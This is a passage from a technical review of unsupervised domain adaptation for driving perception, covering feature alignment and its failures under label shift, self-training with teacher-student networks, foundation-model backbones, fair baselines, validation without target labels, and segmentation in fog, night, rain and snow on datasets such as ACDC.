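| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4 | 81.9 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 |

DANN helped in both transfers where the target contained all ten digits, but did worse than no adaptation in three of the four where it contained only five. In those four, perfect alignment and perfect source accuracy would force the network to assign half of the target images to digits absent from the target, limiting its accuracy to 50 per cent. DANN exceeded 50 per cent once, so its alignment or source accuracy must have been imperfect in that transfer. It scored well below 50 per cent twice, so it must also have confused digits that were present.

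The features can still contain the information about the classes when these errors occur. DANN became steadily less accurate as Johansson and colleagues removed digit classes from the target. But when they froze its features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels, the new classifier did almost as well as a model trained fully on target labels. The features still separated the target classes, but the classifier trained on the source attached the wrong labels to them, as in the one-dimensional example.

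### Lost information and missing overlap

In other cases the feature extractor discards something the target task needs. Suppose it drops colour because game images are more vivid than photographs. Patches of grass and asphalt with a similar texture then receive the same features. If 20 per cent of these patches are grass in the source and 70 per cent in the target, a classifier trained on the source will label them all road and be wrong on 70 per cent of the target patches. Colour would have identified every patch correctly in both domains. Covariate shift can therefore hold for images but fail for the features computed from them. Johansson and colleagues show that it is certain to carry over only if the extractor is invertible, meaning that the image can be recovered from its features.

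Their own bound on the target error has three parts:

- the source error, reweighted to match how often each feature occurs in the target
- a penalty for target features that are rare or absent in the source
- the extra target error caused by information the extractor has discarded

A team can estimate the first two parts from the available data, but needs target labels to estimate the third. An invertible extractor reduces the third part to zero, but it also preserves every difference between the domains, so it cannot create overlap where there was none. A compromise is to penalise features if a second network cannot reconstruct the image from them. Johansson and colleagues expect this to limit the loss of information, but they have not proved it.

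The second part of the bound concerns the support of each distribution, the set of inputs that can occur in it. If covariate shift holds and the source includes every kind of input found in the target, a learner with enough data can find the right labels, even if the inputs' frequencies differ greatly between the two. A labelled set with a few foggy frames among many clear ones could train a model for a mostly foggy target.

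Common measures of distance between distributions do not reflect whether the source covers the target. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the maximum mean discrepancy is larger for a pair of distributions where the source covers the whole target than for a pair where it does not, although only the first pair meets the conditions for reliable transfer. A method that minimises this discrepancy would therefore make larger adjustments for the first pair, which needs less correction.

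Adaptation can succeed even when the domains do not overlap. MNIST and MNIST-M have no images in common, yet adaptation from one to the other works fairly well. Johansson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two datasets share features that let one classifier recognize the digits in both. Game images and street photographs may well share such features, but the overlap argument does not guarantee that training will find them.

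Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, describe the conflict between invariance and adaptability in general terms. Restricting a feature extractor leaves only some of the original classifiers available. The divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, so it can only fall or stay the same. C is a minimum over classifiers, so it can only rise or stay the same. Alignment helps if the divergence falls by more than C rises, which no one can guarantee without target labels.

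Training on more source domains does not remove the conflict either. *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2021) finds the same trade-off with several labelled sources and many classes. The paper describes the difference in labelling between domains as "almost impossible to tackle", because it is a property of the domains themselves.

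Alignment can also make a detector's boxes less accurate, as Zhao and Wang observed. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of cross-domain detection, explains that the alignment loss does not account for the position or size of boxes. If alignment changes the magnitude of a feature that the detector uses to compute a car's width, the predicted boxes can become too wide or too narrow.

### Reweighting the classes

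Most proposed repairs start with class frequencies. Tachet des Combes and colleagues keep the domain discriminator but give each source example a weight that depends on its class:

w_y = P_T(y) / P_S(y)

In the pedestrian example, source frames with pedestrians get a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4 and the others get 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. After weighting, frames with pedestrians make up 40 per cent of both domains, so the features can match without forcing errors.

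The method assumes generalized label shift: the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, though class frequencies may differ. Ordinary label shift requires this of the images themselves, which would rule out fog because it changes how pedestrians look. The generalized version allows fog as long as the extractor gives foggy and clear pedestrians the same feature distribution. If the assumption holds, the sum of the source and target errors is at most twice the highest per-class error rate in the source domain.

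Computing the weights seems to require target labels, but under this assumption the classifier's known error rates are enough. Suppose that on the source it recognises 80 per cent of frames with pedestrians and gives false alarms on 10 per cent of the others. If it reports pedestrians in 38 per cent of target frames, their true share q satisfies

0.8·q + 0.1·(1 − q) = 0.38

so q is 0.40. With more classes this becomes a system of linear equations. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve it approximately after each pass through the data, keeping the weights non-negative, and move the old weights halfway towards the new ones.

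Fog can break this calculation. If the classifier recognises only 40 per cent of the foggy frames with pedestrians, it reports pedestrians in 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 22 per cent of target frames. The equation then gives q = 0.17, so the weight for pedestrians is 1.7 instead of 4. The predictions alone cannot distinguish missed pedestrians from absent ones. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) describes this as an identifiability problem, which arises when class frequencies and the appearance of classes change together.

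In tests, reweighting helped most where the class frequencies differed most. On VisDA with its original frequencies, it raised DANN's accuracy from 61.9 to 63.5 per cent. With 70 per cent of the source images removed from half the classes, it raised accuracy from 52.9 to 60.2 per cent, and using the true weights gave 62.1. The reweighted version also beat DANN on all 100 digit tasks with artificially changed frequencies. The estimated weights did not fully converge to the true ones, and no theorem guarantees that they will.

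Reweighting would not repair the one-dimensional counterexample, because each class makes up half of each domain and so all weights equal 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues need a further assumption for weighted alignment to produce the correct match, for instance that each class occupies its own region of feature space, the same one in both domains. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) gives a similar limit for all reweighting methods, which cannot be expected to adapt reliably if no single rule labels both domains well.

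### Matching in one direction only

Wu and colleagues relax the alignment itself. Target features must lie where there are source features, but source features may also lie elsewhere. Formally, for every feature value z,

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

where β = 0 is exact alignment. In the pedestrian example β must be at least 3, because pedestrians are four times as common in the target.

One version of the method applies this rule by sorting. In each batch, the discriminator scores the source examples, and only the fraction 1/(1 + β) that looks most like the target counts towards the domain loss. With β = 3, this is a quarter of the source frames. Frames with pedestrians are 10 per cent of the source, so if that quarter includes all of them, they make up 40 per cent of it, the same share as in the target.

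On artificial data with balanced source classes and a 10-to-90 split in the target, DANN reached 59.1 per cent accuracy, source-only training 89.4 and the sorting version 99.9. Another version averaged 66.4 at β = 2 and varied widely between runs, although a β of 0.8 should have been enough. In the transfer from MNIST to USPS with digits 0 to 4, the relaxed versions scored between 71.6 and 81.0, all above DANN's 50.0 but some below the source-only model's 74.3.

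A suitable β depends on the target's class frequencies, and a large β weakens the guarantee. The bound of Wu and colleagues multiplies the source error by 1 + β, so with β = 3, a source error of 4 per cent allows a target error of 16 per cent before the bound's other terms are added.

The guarantee also requires that almost every target input be connected, through a chain of similar target inputs with the same label, to one that also occurs in the source. A drive from clear weather into gradually thickening fog might provide such chains. Images from a game and from real streets probably do not, and neither does the one-dimensional counterexample, where a gap separates the two ranges. Wu and colleagues leave open how to guarantee that training finds the right alignment without such chains.

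### Aligning each class separately

The most direct fix is to align features class by class, as Zhuang and colleagues do in their detector. Class frequencies then no longer matter, and if the labels are correct, the reversed match in the counterexample cannot occur.

The right way to match features depends on how the data arise. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a 2021 theoretical result by Veitch and colleagues that features should match within each class if the label causes the data, and overall if the data cause the label. Driving images mostly fit the first case, since a pedestrian in the street causes the pixels that show the pedestrian.

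Several labelled source domains can make up for some of the missing target labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, look for features that have the same distribution within each class in every source, for example in clear weather, rain and darkness. They assume that at least some of these features stay the same in the target. The resulting classifier ignores features that vary between sources, even though some might have helped. If the invariant features are identified correctly, they can also be used to check any other adapted model, because they give a lower bound, without target labels, on its target error. A fleet with labelled data from only one setting can't use this approach.

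With a single source, class-by-class alignment relies on pseudo-labels, the network's own predictions on target data, and assumes that most of them are right. In the one-dimensional counterexample, a classifier trained on the shifted features gives pseudo-label 1 to every target input with z above 1/2. Under these pseudo-labels, each class has exactly the same features in both domains, so the class-by-class loss is zero even though every pseudo-label is wrong.

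## Self-training, fair baselines and what alignment adds

Class-by-class alignment uses a network's own predictions on target images to decide which features to match. Self-training goes further and trains the network on those predictions as if they were labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, call self-training the dominant approach to adapting segmentation networks. Scores on the standard GTA5-to-Cityscapes test have risen by more than 30 points since the adversarial methods of 2018. Much of that rise comes from better backbones and stronger image augmentation, which a source-only model can also use.

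### A teacher and a student

In the simplest form of self-training, a network trains on the source and predicts labels for the target images, and then a new network trains on both sets. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) found that this raised mIoU only from 71.8 to 73.6 when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes, while a method that kept updating the pseudo-labels during training reached 79.8.

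Methods of the second kind keep two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient descent. The teacher supplies the pseudo-labels, and its weights are a moving average of the student's:

θ_teacher ← α·θ_teacher + (1 − α)·θ_student

With α = 0.999, a common choice, the influence of any one version of the student halves about every 700 steps, so a single bad batch barely changes the labels. With clear weather as the source and fog as the target, one training step goes as follows:

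1. The student trains on a labelled clear image in the ordinary way.
2. The teacher receives a foggy image, at most flipped or rescaled, and predicts its labels.
3. The method checks how confident the teacher is. In segmentation, it usually computes q, the share of pixels whose highest class probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.968. In detection, it usually discards boxes with a confidence below about 0.8.
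4. The student receives a strongly altered version of the same foggy image, with changed colours, erased patches or objects pasted in from a source image. It trains to reproduce the teacher's labels. In segmentation, q multiplies this part of the loss, so an image on which 60 per cent of pixels pass the threshold has a weight of 0.6.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The student is trained to match the teacher's prediction from a harder version of the image, so it must rely on cues that survive the alteration. In fog experiments by Kay and colleagues, a self-trained detector scored 52.6 AP50 when the student's images were only flipped and rescaled. Adding colour changes raised this to 59.0, and also erasing patches raised it to 63.1. Using a moving average of the student's weights as the teacher mattered about as much. The detector scored 52.9 with a fixed teacher,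 53.8 when the student was its own teacher, and 63.5 with the averaged teacher.

### How errors feed back

If the teacher labels a snow-covered sidewalk as road, the student learns to do the same, and the next teacher repeats the mistake with more confidence. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026) call this confirmation bias in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

A confidence threshold filters out only the mistakes the teacher is unsure about, and it leaves the student learning mostly from pixels that were already easy. In detection, the threshold can also create errors. Suppose the teacher gives a pedestrian in fog a confidence of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.8, the pedestrian disappears from the pseudo-labels, and the student may learn to treat that region as background. Kay and colleagues avoid this by training the student directly on the teacher's scores, so the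 pedestrian stays at 0.6. The average rose only from 63.7 to 64.0, which is about as much as repeated runs varied.

A confidence threshold doesn't help if the teacher is confidently wrong throughout, as in the one-dimensional example of Zhao and colleagues. Real cases are milder, but they persist even with stronger backbones. Li and colleagues gave a leading self-training method a backbone from 2025, and the adapted network still confused sky with road in fog and snow. To reduce such errors, they pasted patches that the teacher had labelled confidently over uncertain patches of the same class in the same image. This improved the result, though they suspect it works less well on very dark nights, when sky and vegetation look alike.

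### The rise on GTA5 to Cityscapes

Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool introduced two of the most influential methods, DAFormer and HRDA, in 2022, and MIC, with Haoran Wang, in 2023. DAFormer replaced the usual ResNet-101 backbone with MiT-B5, a transformer that can relate distant parts of an image. It also shows the network rare classes more often and penalises features that drift from those learned in pre-training. HRDA combines views of the image at several resolutions. MIC hides patches of the target image, often 70 per cent of it, and trains the student to label the hidden parts from their surroundings.

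The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes, and IoU for three classes that adversarial alignment handled badly. All but the last two rows are from the comparison by Cheon and colleagues. The last two use a large pretrained network described below. DACS is an early self-training method that pastes source objects into target images.

| Method | Backbone | mIoU | Traffic sign | Bicycle | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
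| ADVENT (adversarial) | ResNet-101 | 45.5 | 24.7 | 32.4 | 1.7 |
| DACS | ResNet-101 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| DAFormer | MiT-B5 | 68.3 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| HRDA | MiT-B5 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| MIC | MiT-B5 | 75.9 | 71.3 | 68.5 | 80.4 |
| Cheon and colleagues | MiT-B5 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 83.4 |
| VFM-UDA++ | DINOv2-L | 79.8 | – | – | – |
| Oracle | DINOv2-L | 85.0 | – | – | – |

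Small and rare classes improved most. From ADVENT to MIC, IoU rose by 47 points for traffic signs and 36 for bicycles, but by only 8 for road, which started at 89.4.

The list mixes changes in training method with a change of network. Cheon and colleagues separated the two by running the training methods of DAFormer, HRDA and MIC on both ResNet-101 and DAFormer's transformer. The three methods scored 57.6, 62.7 and 63.5 with ResNet-101, and 66.7, 73.7 and 75.2 with the transformer. Moving from DAFormer's training method to MIC's added 5.9 to 8.5 points, while changing the network added 9.1 to 11.7.

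### What the backbone contributes

Recent methods start from vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on large, varied image collections. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from unlabeled images. Such collections very probably contain real street scenes, so a network built on one of these models has been trained on more than game images even before adaptation.

In *VFM-UDA++*, Englert and Dubbelman (2025) combined the large version of DINOv2 with self-training and reached the 79.8 shown in the table. The same network trained only on GTA5 scored 71.8, more than DAFormer had reached with adaptation. Adaptation still closed 61 per cent of the gap to the oracle, but that gap was only 13 points, less than half what it was when Tsai and colleagues tested AdaptSegNet in 2018.

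*Rein++* (2025) allows the same comparison across six backbones, again from GTA5 to Cityscapes.

| Backbone | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Large | 62.4 | 72.0 | 9.6 |
| EVA02 Large | 67.8 | 76.7 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 Large | 70.7 | 76.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL-C 6B | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 71.9 | 77.0 | 5.1 |
| Radio Giant | 71.9 | 78.2 | 6.3 |

The weakest backbones gained the most. Even these figures may overstate what the target images contributed, because the source-only networks had only basic augmentation. The adapted networks also used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a pretrained network that outlines objects without naming them. Removing the component that uses SAM lowered the adapted DINOv2 Large network's score from 76.9 to 71.8, barely above its source-only score.

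A better backbone does not help every class. The adapted DINOv2 Large network beat MIC on people (83.8 to 79.8) but trailed it on sidewalks (63.4 to 80.1).

The size of the gain also depends on the labelled source data. Englert and colleagues kept Cityscapes as the target and varied the source, using both synthetic datasets (SYNTHIA, SynScapes and UrbanSyn) and real ones (BDD and Vistas).

| Labelled source data | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
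|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

With three varied real datasets as the source, adaptation added nothing on Cityscapes. Englert and colleagues conclude that adaptation is not a key technology for automated driving but can serve as a fallback where the source data differ greatly from the target. In the second and third rows, replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points but the adapted model's by only 0.7. This makes adaptation useful as a fallback, because a team without target labels cannot know in advance which source dataset will suit its roads.

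Adding unlabelled images improves results less dependably. Adding more Cityscapes photographs to the target data lowered the score from 79.8 to 79.5. Englert and Dubbelman reached 82.2 by combining three synthetic source datasets with five real target datasets, but MIC fell from 75.9 to 73.7 on the same enlarged data.

The pattern extends to panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects. In *MC-PanDA++* (2026), switching to a DINOv2 backbone raised the source-only (unadapted) score by 5.2 points on Cityscapes and 8.5 on Vistas.

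### Align and Distill

Object detection went through a similar correction. Kay and colleagues suspected that published gains came partly from weak baselines, so they rebuilt five earlier methods in one framework, Align and Distill (ALDI), with the same ResNet-50 backbone, pre-training and image size. SADA uses only adversarial alignment, and Probabilistic Teacher uses only self-training. Adaptive Teacher and the detection version of MIC use both, while Unbiased Mean Teacher combines self-training with image translation.

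They argue that a fair source-only baseline should use every technique that works without target images. Strong augmentation of the source images and weight averaging both qualify, although earlier papers had often given them only to the adapted model. Adding them raised the source-only score on Foggy Cityscapes by 7.2 points, from 51.9 to 59.1 AP50, and the oracle's by 2.6. A self-trained detector scored 63.7, so adaptation gained 4.6 points over the fair baseline, compared with the 11.8 it would seem to have gained over the old one.

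On SIM10K to Cityscapes, the fair source-only model beat all five earlier methods and lost only to ALDI++, a new design by Kay and colleagues that uses self-training without a discriminator. In fog, ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of the oracle, while the earlier methods closed less than half of the gap. None of the earlier methods matched a fair oracle on any dataset, although some papers had reported that they did.

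Differences between published scores were just as unreliable. Adaptive Teacher and MIC were 3.3 points apart in fog, but the two papers had used different test labels. On the same labels, MIC's original model scored higher. When Kay and colleagues rebuilt both methods with the same code and the original VGG-16 backbone, Adaptive Teacher scored clearly higher, but the difference was smaller with a modern backbone.

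Stronger networks reduced the benefit of adaptation here too. A source-only detector with ResNet-50 beat every adapted detector built on VGG, and a source-only detector with the transformer ViTDet beat every adapted one built on ResNet-50. In fog, the gap between the source-only model and the oracle shrank as the backbone or its pre-training improved, and with ViTDet only ALDI++ and MIC beat the source-only model. On SIM10K to Cityscapes, the ViTDet source-only model scored 81.7, ALDI++ 81.8 and the oracle 89.8, so adaptation closed almost none of the gap.

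An ablation in fog compares alignment with self-training directly:

| Training | AP50 |
|---|---|
| Fair source-only model | 59.1 |
| With adversarial alignment | 61.7 |
| With self-training | 63.7 |
| With both | 63.9 |

Alignment added 2.6 points on its own but only 0.2 on top of self-training, which is within the variation between runs. Kay and colleagues also found that it made training less stable, so they left it out of ALDI++.

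The fog is artificial, and the source contains clear copies of the foggy images, which should favour alignment. This makes the small gain more striking. Real fog could still give a different result, since the ranking of the methods changed between datasets.

### The case for keeping a discriminator

Alignment may add so little partly because self-training already brings source and target features closer together, leaving less difference for a discriminator to remove. Kay and colleagues measured the distance between source and target features by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each. Self-training reduced this distance even though its loss has no term for it, and in fog it did so more than the adversarial methods did.

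Alignment is still useful on its own, gaining 2.6 points in fog, more than half of what self-training gained. An image-level discriminator gained 3.9 points over the weaker baseline of 51.9. On SIM10K to Cityscapes, an instance-level discriminator raised a similar baseline from 70.8 to 73.3, but using both levels gave only 71.5. The best arrangement therefore differs between datasets, and a team would need target labels to find it.

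Adaptive Teacher combines self-training with adversarial alignment by placing an image-level discriminator behind a gradient reversal layer on the student's features. The reversed gradient directly changes only the student, and the teacher changes through the moving average of the student's weights. Adaptive Teacher and MIC, which both keep a discriminator, were consistently the best of the five earlier methods. They also used strong augmentation and an averaged teacher, so their results don't show that the discriminator helped. Better evidence that alignment helps comes from the 2025 teacher–student detector of He and colleagues, which gained 3.4 points in dense fog when they changed how strongly it aligned each region. Aligning every region equally may be a poor way to combine alignment with self-training.

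Alignment has its clearest theoretical advantage where the first pseudo-labels are poor. If a daytime detector finds one pedestrian in ten at night, its pseudo-labels omit the other nine, and self-training may reinforce the omission. Training a discriminator requires only knowing which images were taken at night, so it can start to change the features before any pseudo-label is right. Kay and colleagues showed that the starting point matters. They first trained the teacher on strongly augmented source images, instead of starting self-training from general pre-training, and gained 4.7 points and reached a good score ten times faster. But that improvement came from augmentation, which is easier to use than a discriminator. Alignment would be worth the trouble where no augmentation of the source resembles the target.

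Some recent methods match features without an adversary. Cheon and colleagues compute a fixed average DINOv3 feature for each class from the labelled source images. The student learns to place its features near the average for the correct class and away from the others. This keeps the classes apart and avoids a second network that could unbalance the training. It raised MIC from 75.2 to 76.2 mIoU, and DACS with ResNet-101 from 55.9 to 58.1. Englert and Dubbelman penalise the distance between the student's features and those of a pretrained vision model on both source and target images. The penalty added 1.0 point with GTA5 as the source and 0.3 with the larger datasets.

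### Choosing settings without target labels

Nearly all these scores, including those of Kay and colleagues, depend on settings chosen with labelled target images, which a real user would not have. Li and colleagues, for example, tuned their settings on labelled ACDC images. Without such labels, nobody can check which value of λ works best or when to stop training.

Adaptation can reduce accuracy if its settings are poorly chosen. When Tsai and colleagues varied λ, feature alignment beat the unadapted network at only one of four values, so a team picking one of them at random would probably have lost accuracy by adapting. Source accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings, because it can keep rising while target accuracy falls, as Zhao and colleagues observed with DANN. Self-training also has settings to choose, such as the threshold, α and the strength of the augmentation.

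*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes the problem of picking one network from all combinations of algorithm, settings and training step. Five algorithms with ten settings each, saved at 20 points in training, already give 1,000 candidates. The user needs a validator, a score that requires no target labels but ranks the candidates roughly as their target accuracy would. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out that this leaves open which data to compute the score on and how to define it.

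Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe several validators. Deep embedded validation measures the loss on labelled source images, giving more weight to those that resemble target images. Soft neighbourhood density (SND) scores how well the target features form clusters, and assumes that the network has not put them all in the same cluster. A third method learns to predict accuracy from five signals, including the entropy of the predictions, but needs another adaptation task with target labels for training.

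The one-dimensional example shows how such scores can fail. After the wrong alignment, the two domains have the same features and the classifier makes no source errors, but it gets every target label wrong. Deep embedded validation then weights all source examples equally and gives a loss of zero. Entropy doesn't reveal the errors either, since the classifier can be equally confident in both domains. Reverse validation, which adapts back to the source and checks the labels there, also gives a perfect score if the second model finds the same alignment.

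In a larger test, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 versions of such scores on networks trained with ten algorithms, including DANN, maximum mean discrepancy and maximum classifier discrepancy. Kay and colleagues cite both studies, along with their own earlier work on sonar video, as evidence that adaptation may bring no improvement under realistic validation. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) checked how the original papers on many adaptation methods chose their settings. Many described no procedure, and several used target data, which makes their results look too good.

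The most dependable validator is a small set of labelled target images, though Musgrave and colleagues note that the task is then no longer unsupervised. These labels can also be used for training. Englert and colleagues took a source-only model trained on three synthetic datasets and trained it further on 186 labelled Cityscapes images, which would take about 280 hours to label at 90 minutes each. Its score rose 3.3 points, from 79.7 to 83.0, compared with a gain of 1.8 points from adaptation without labels. Combining adaptation with the same 186 labelled images gave 85.1, equal to the score of a model trained on all 2,975.

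## Fog, rain, snow and night in camera images

Even a small set of labelled images is hard to obtain in bad weather, because people may be unable to identify what parts of each image show. Fog, rain, snow and darkness change how some objects look and destroy information about others. Feature alignment can compensate for changes in appearance, but it cannot recover lost information. It may instead train a network to predict whatever usually appears in that part of the scene.

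### How fog removes contrast

In the fog model behind Foggy Cityscapes, the share of an object's own colour that reaches the camera is t = exp(−βℓ), where ℓ is the distance in metres and β the thickness of the fog. Scattered light supplies the rest. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands directly in front of a lighter wall. The scattered light adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out of the difference between them:

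I_wall − I_coat = (R_wall − R_coat)·exp(−βℓ)

Here, I is the brightness in the foggy image and R is the brightness in clear air. Suppose the contrast in clear air is 60 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and β is 0.02, which gives a visibility of 150 metres. The contrast in fog is then 40 levels at 20 metres but only 8 at 100 metres.

If the distance is known, software can undo the fog by subtracting the scattered light and dividing by t. This restores the full 60 levels, but it also divides the camera's random noise by t. With noise of 2 levels in the original image, the results are:

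| Distance | t | Contrast in fog | Noise after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.67 | 40 | 3 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 8 | 15 |
| 200 m | 0.02 | 1 | 109 |

The pedestrian stands out clearly in the corrected image at 20 metres, but at 200 metres the noise is almost twice the contrast. Averaging over many pixels reduces noise, which helps with a large building but does little for a pedestrian a few pixels tall.

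Alignment can handle the pedestrian at 20 metres, because the features only have to respond to 40 levels of contrast as they did to 60. At 200 metres, images with and without the pedestrian are almost identical, so any network computes almost the same features for both. Adversarial training still pushes these features towards those of clear images, where the far end of a street nearly always shows a recognisable surface. If that surface is empty road in 99 clear images out of 100, a network that has learned the usual layout will predict road even when a pedestrian is there.

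### Regions that annotators could not read

ACDC can be used to estimate how much each condition hides. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded fog, night, rain and snow on separate drives and kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. Annotators labeled each image, then checked their labels against the matching clear view and the video. A mask marks every pixel whose label changed, since the first image alone was not enough to label it.

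The mask allows a version of IoU that accounts for confidence. The network gives each pixel a class and a confidence. A low-confidence pixel counts as correct if the mask marks it as unreadable, and as an error otherwise. Sakaridis and colleagues scored the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ once with full confidence everywhere and once with the true mask as its confidence.

| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
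|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| True mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Difference | 4.4 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The difference roughly measures how often the network misjudged regions that people could not read either. It is largest at night and small in rain and snow, and two other networks showed the same pattern. The network's own class probabilities were a poor substitute for the mask. Using them as the confidence lowered the score over all conditions from 70.0 to 67.8.

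### Early methods in real weather

Adversarial methods that had worked on game images often failed on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues used the same architecture for every method and adapted networks from Cityscapes to each condition separately. CLAN is an adversarial method designed to keep classes apart. FDA, which has no discriminator, gives source images the colours and lighting of target images by replacing the low-frequency part of their spectrum with that of the target images. The table shows mIoU.

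| Condition | Source-only | AdaptSegNet | ADVENT | CLAN | FDA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.5 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 52.2 |
| Night | 30.1 | 29.7 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 45.4 |
| Rain | 44.5 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 | 57.6 |
| Snow | 40.2 | 35.3 | 32.1 | 37.7 | 46.9 | 56.8 |

AdaptSegNet did better than no adaptation only in rain. All three adversarial methods did worse than no adaptation in snow, as would be expected if snow changes what a white surface is likely to be as well as how surfaces look. FDA closed between 32 per cent (in fog) and 67 per cent (in rain) of the gap to the oracle.

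With all four conditions combined into a single target, AdaptSegNet lowered the score from 38.0 to 33.4 and ADVENT lowered it to 32.7. AdaptSegNet did much worse on small objects, falling from 27.7 to 9.7 on traffic signs and from 19.7 to 4.3 on poles. ADVENT, which trains the network to be as certain on target images as on source images, lowered the IoU for sky from 44.2 to 18.3.

Night is the worst condition, with or without adaptation. It was the hardest for every network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained with labels. *LiDSeg* (2026), which pretrains a small network on synthetic weather and then tunes it on ACDC's labels, also finds night the most challenging. Rare classes explain part of the low average. DeepLabv3+ had an IoU of 8.3 for trucks at night, compared with more than 60 in the other conditions. Excluding trucks, its average IoU would still be lower at night (62) than in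 fog (69), the next worst condition.

The same network performed worst on vulnerable road users in fog. It scored 53.5 for people in fog, compared with 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow, and its results for riders and bicycles were also lowest in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to distant objects being both small and low in contrast. These networks had trained on labelled images of each condition, so unfamiliarity with fog cannot be the reason.

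Training on night images transfers to other conditions better than training on those conditions transfers to night. DeepLabv3+ scored 58.5 in fog when trained only on night images, but 40.7 at night when trained on fog. A team that can label images from only one adverse condition has some reason to choose night.

### Computed fog and real fog

Much of the evidence that adaptation works in fog comes from synthetic fog. On Foggy Cityscapes, the detector of Saito and colleagues closed 70 per cent of the gap to the oracle. In ACDC's real fog, the segmentation methods AdaptSegNet and ADVENT lost accuracy, and CLAN closed 29 per cent of the gap. Because detection and segmentation are different tasks, these figures don't show exactly how much of a gain on synthetic fog would carry over to real fog.

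Models that other groups trained before ACDC existed allow a closer comparison. Sakaridis and colleagues measured the models' mIoU on ACDC's real fog images, and the table shows the results.

| Model | Training images | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 |
| SFSU | Foggy Cityscapes | 45.6 |
| CMAda | refined computed fog, real fog from Zurich | 51.2 |
| GCMA | Cityscapes, Dark Zurich | 52.4 |

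Computed fog alone brought no gain, while adding real fog came with an improvement of almost 5 points. However, GCMA in the last row did better in fog than the fog specialist, even though Dark Zurich is a dataset for adaptation to night. Real target images apparently help even when they show conditions other than fog. ACDC also comes from Switzerland, so part of both gains may come from familiarity with Swiss streets.

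### Matched views of one place

A domain discriminator compares foggy images as a group with clear images as a group, so training against it can match the features of a foggy wall with those of a clear van. If each foggy image is paired with a clear image of the same place, the wall can be compared with itself. Contrastive Model Adaptation (CMA, 2023) uses such pairs to pull features of the same place together and push features of unrelated places apart. It needs no labels for either image. A fleet that drives the same routes repeatedly could collect these pairs at low cost.

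*Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists CMA at 50.4 on ACDC, compared with 38.0 for a source-only network of the same design. Scores rose from 44.2 to 79.0 for sky, from 26.2 to 52.7 for sidewalk and from 43.1 to 54.2 for person.

Refign, also from 2023, uses the clear view to correct the pseudo-labels for the bad-weather image. Added to the self-training method HRDA, it raised the overall score from 68.0 to 72.1. Vegetation gained 14 points and sky 10, but people lost about 1 point. This fits the data, because buildings and trees are still there when the car returns in clear weather, but the pedestrians have gone, so the clear image has no information about them.

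Matched views supply some of the missing information during training, but on the road the network receives only the foggy image. It may have learned to predict well what kind of building stands behind the fog, but it cannot detect a pedestrian who leaves no trace in the image.

### From easy images to hard ones

Pseudo-labels are more accurate in thin fog than in dense fog. CoDA, published in 2024, therefore adapts the network through intermediate domains, from easy to hard. After learning from lightly degraded images, the network produces the pseudo-labels for badly degraded ones. Built on HRDA, CoDA reached 72.6 on ACDC, 4.6 points more than HRDA alone.

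Wang, Chen and colleagues object that someone has to define in advance what counts as easy. Their method, HeuSCM, learns the order of classes during training. Like other self-training methods, it pastes objects from source images into target images, and a second network decides which half of the classes in each source image to paste. This scheduler receives a reward for each class, made up of two parts:

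- how similar the average feature of the class is in the two domains
- how different it is, within the target domain, from the average features of the other classes

The method weights each class in proportion to V^(−α), where V is the class's expected reward, so that common classes do not dominate. With α = 1, a class with half the expected reward of another gets twice the weight.

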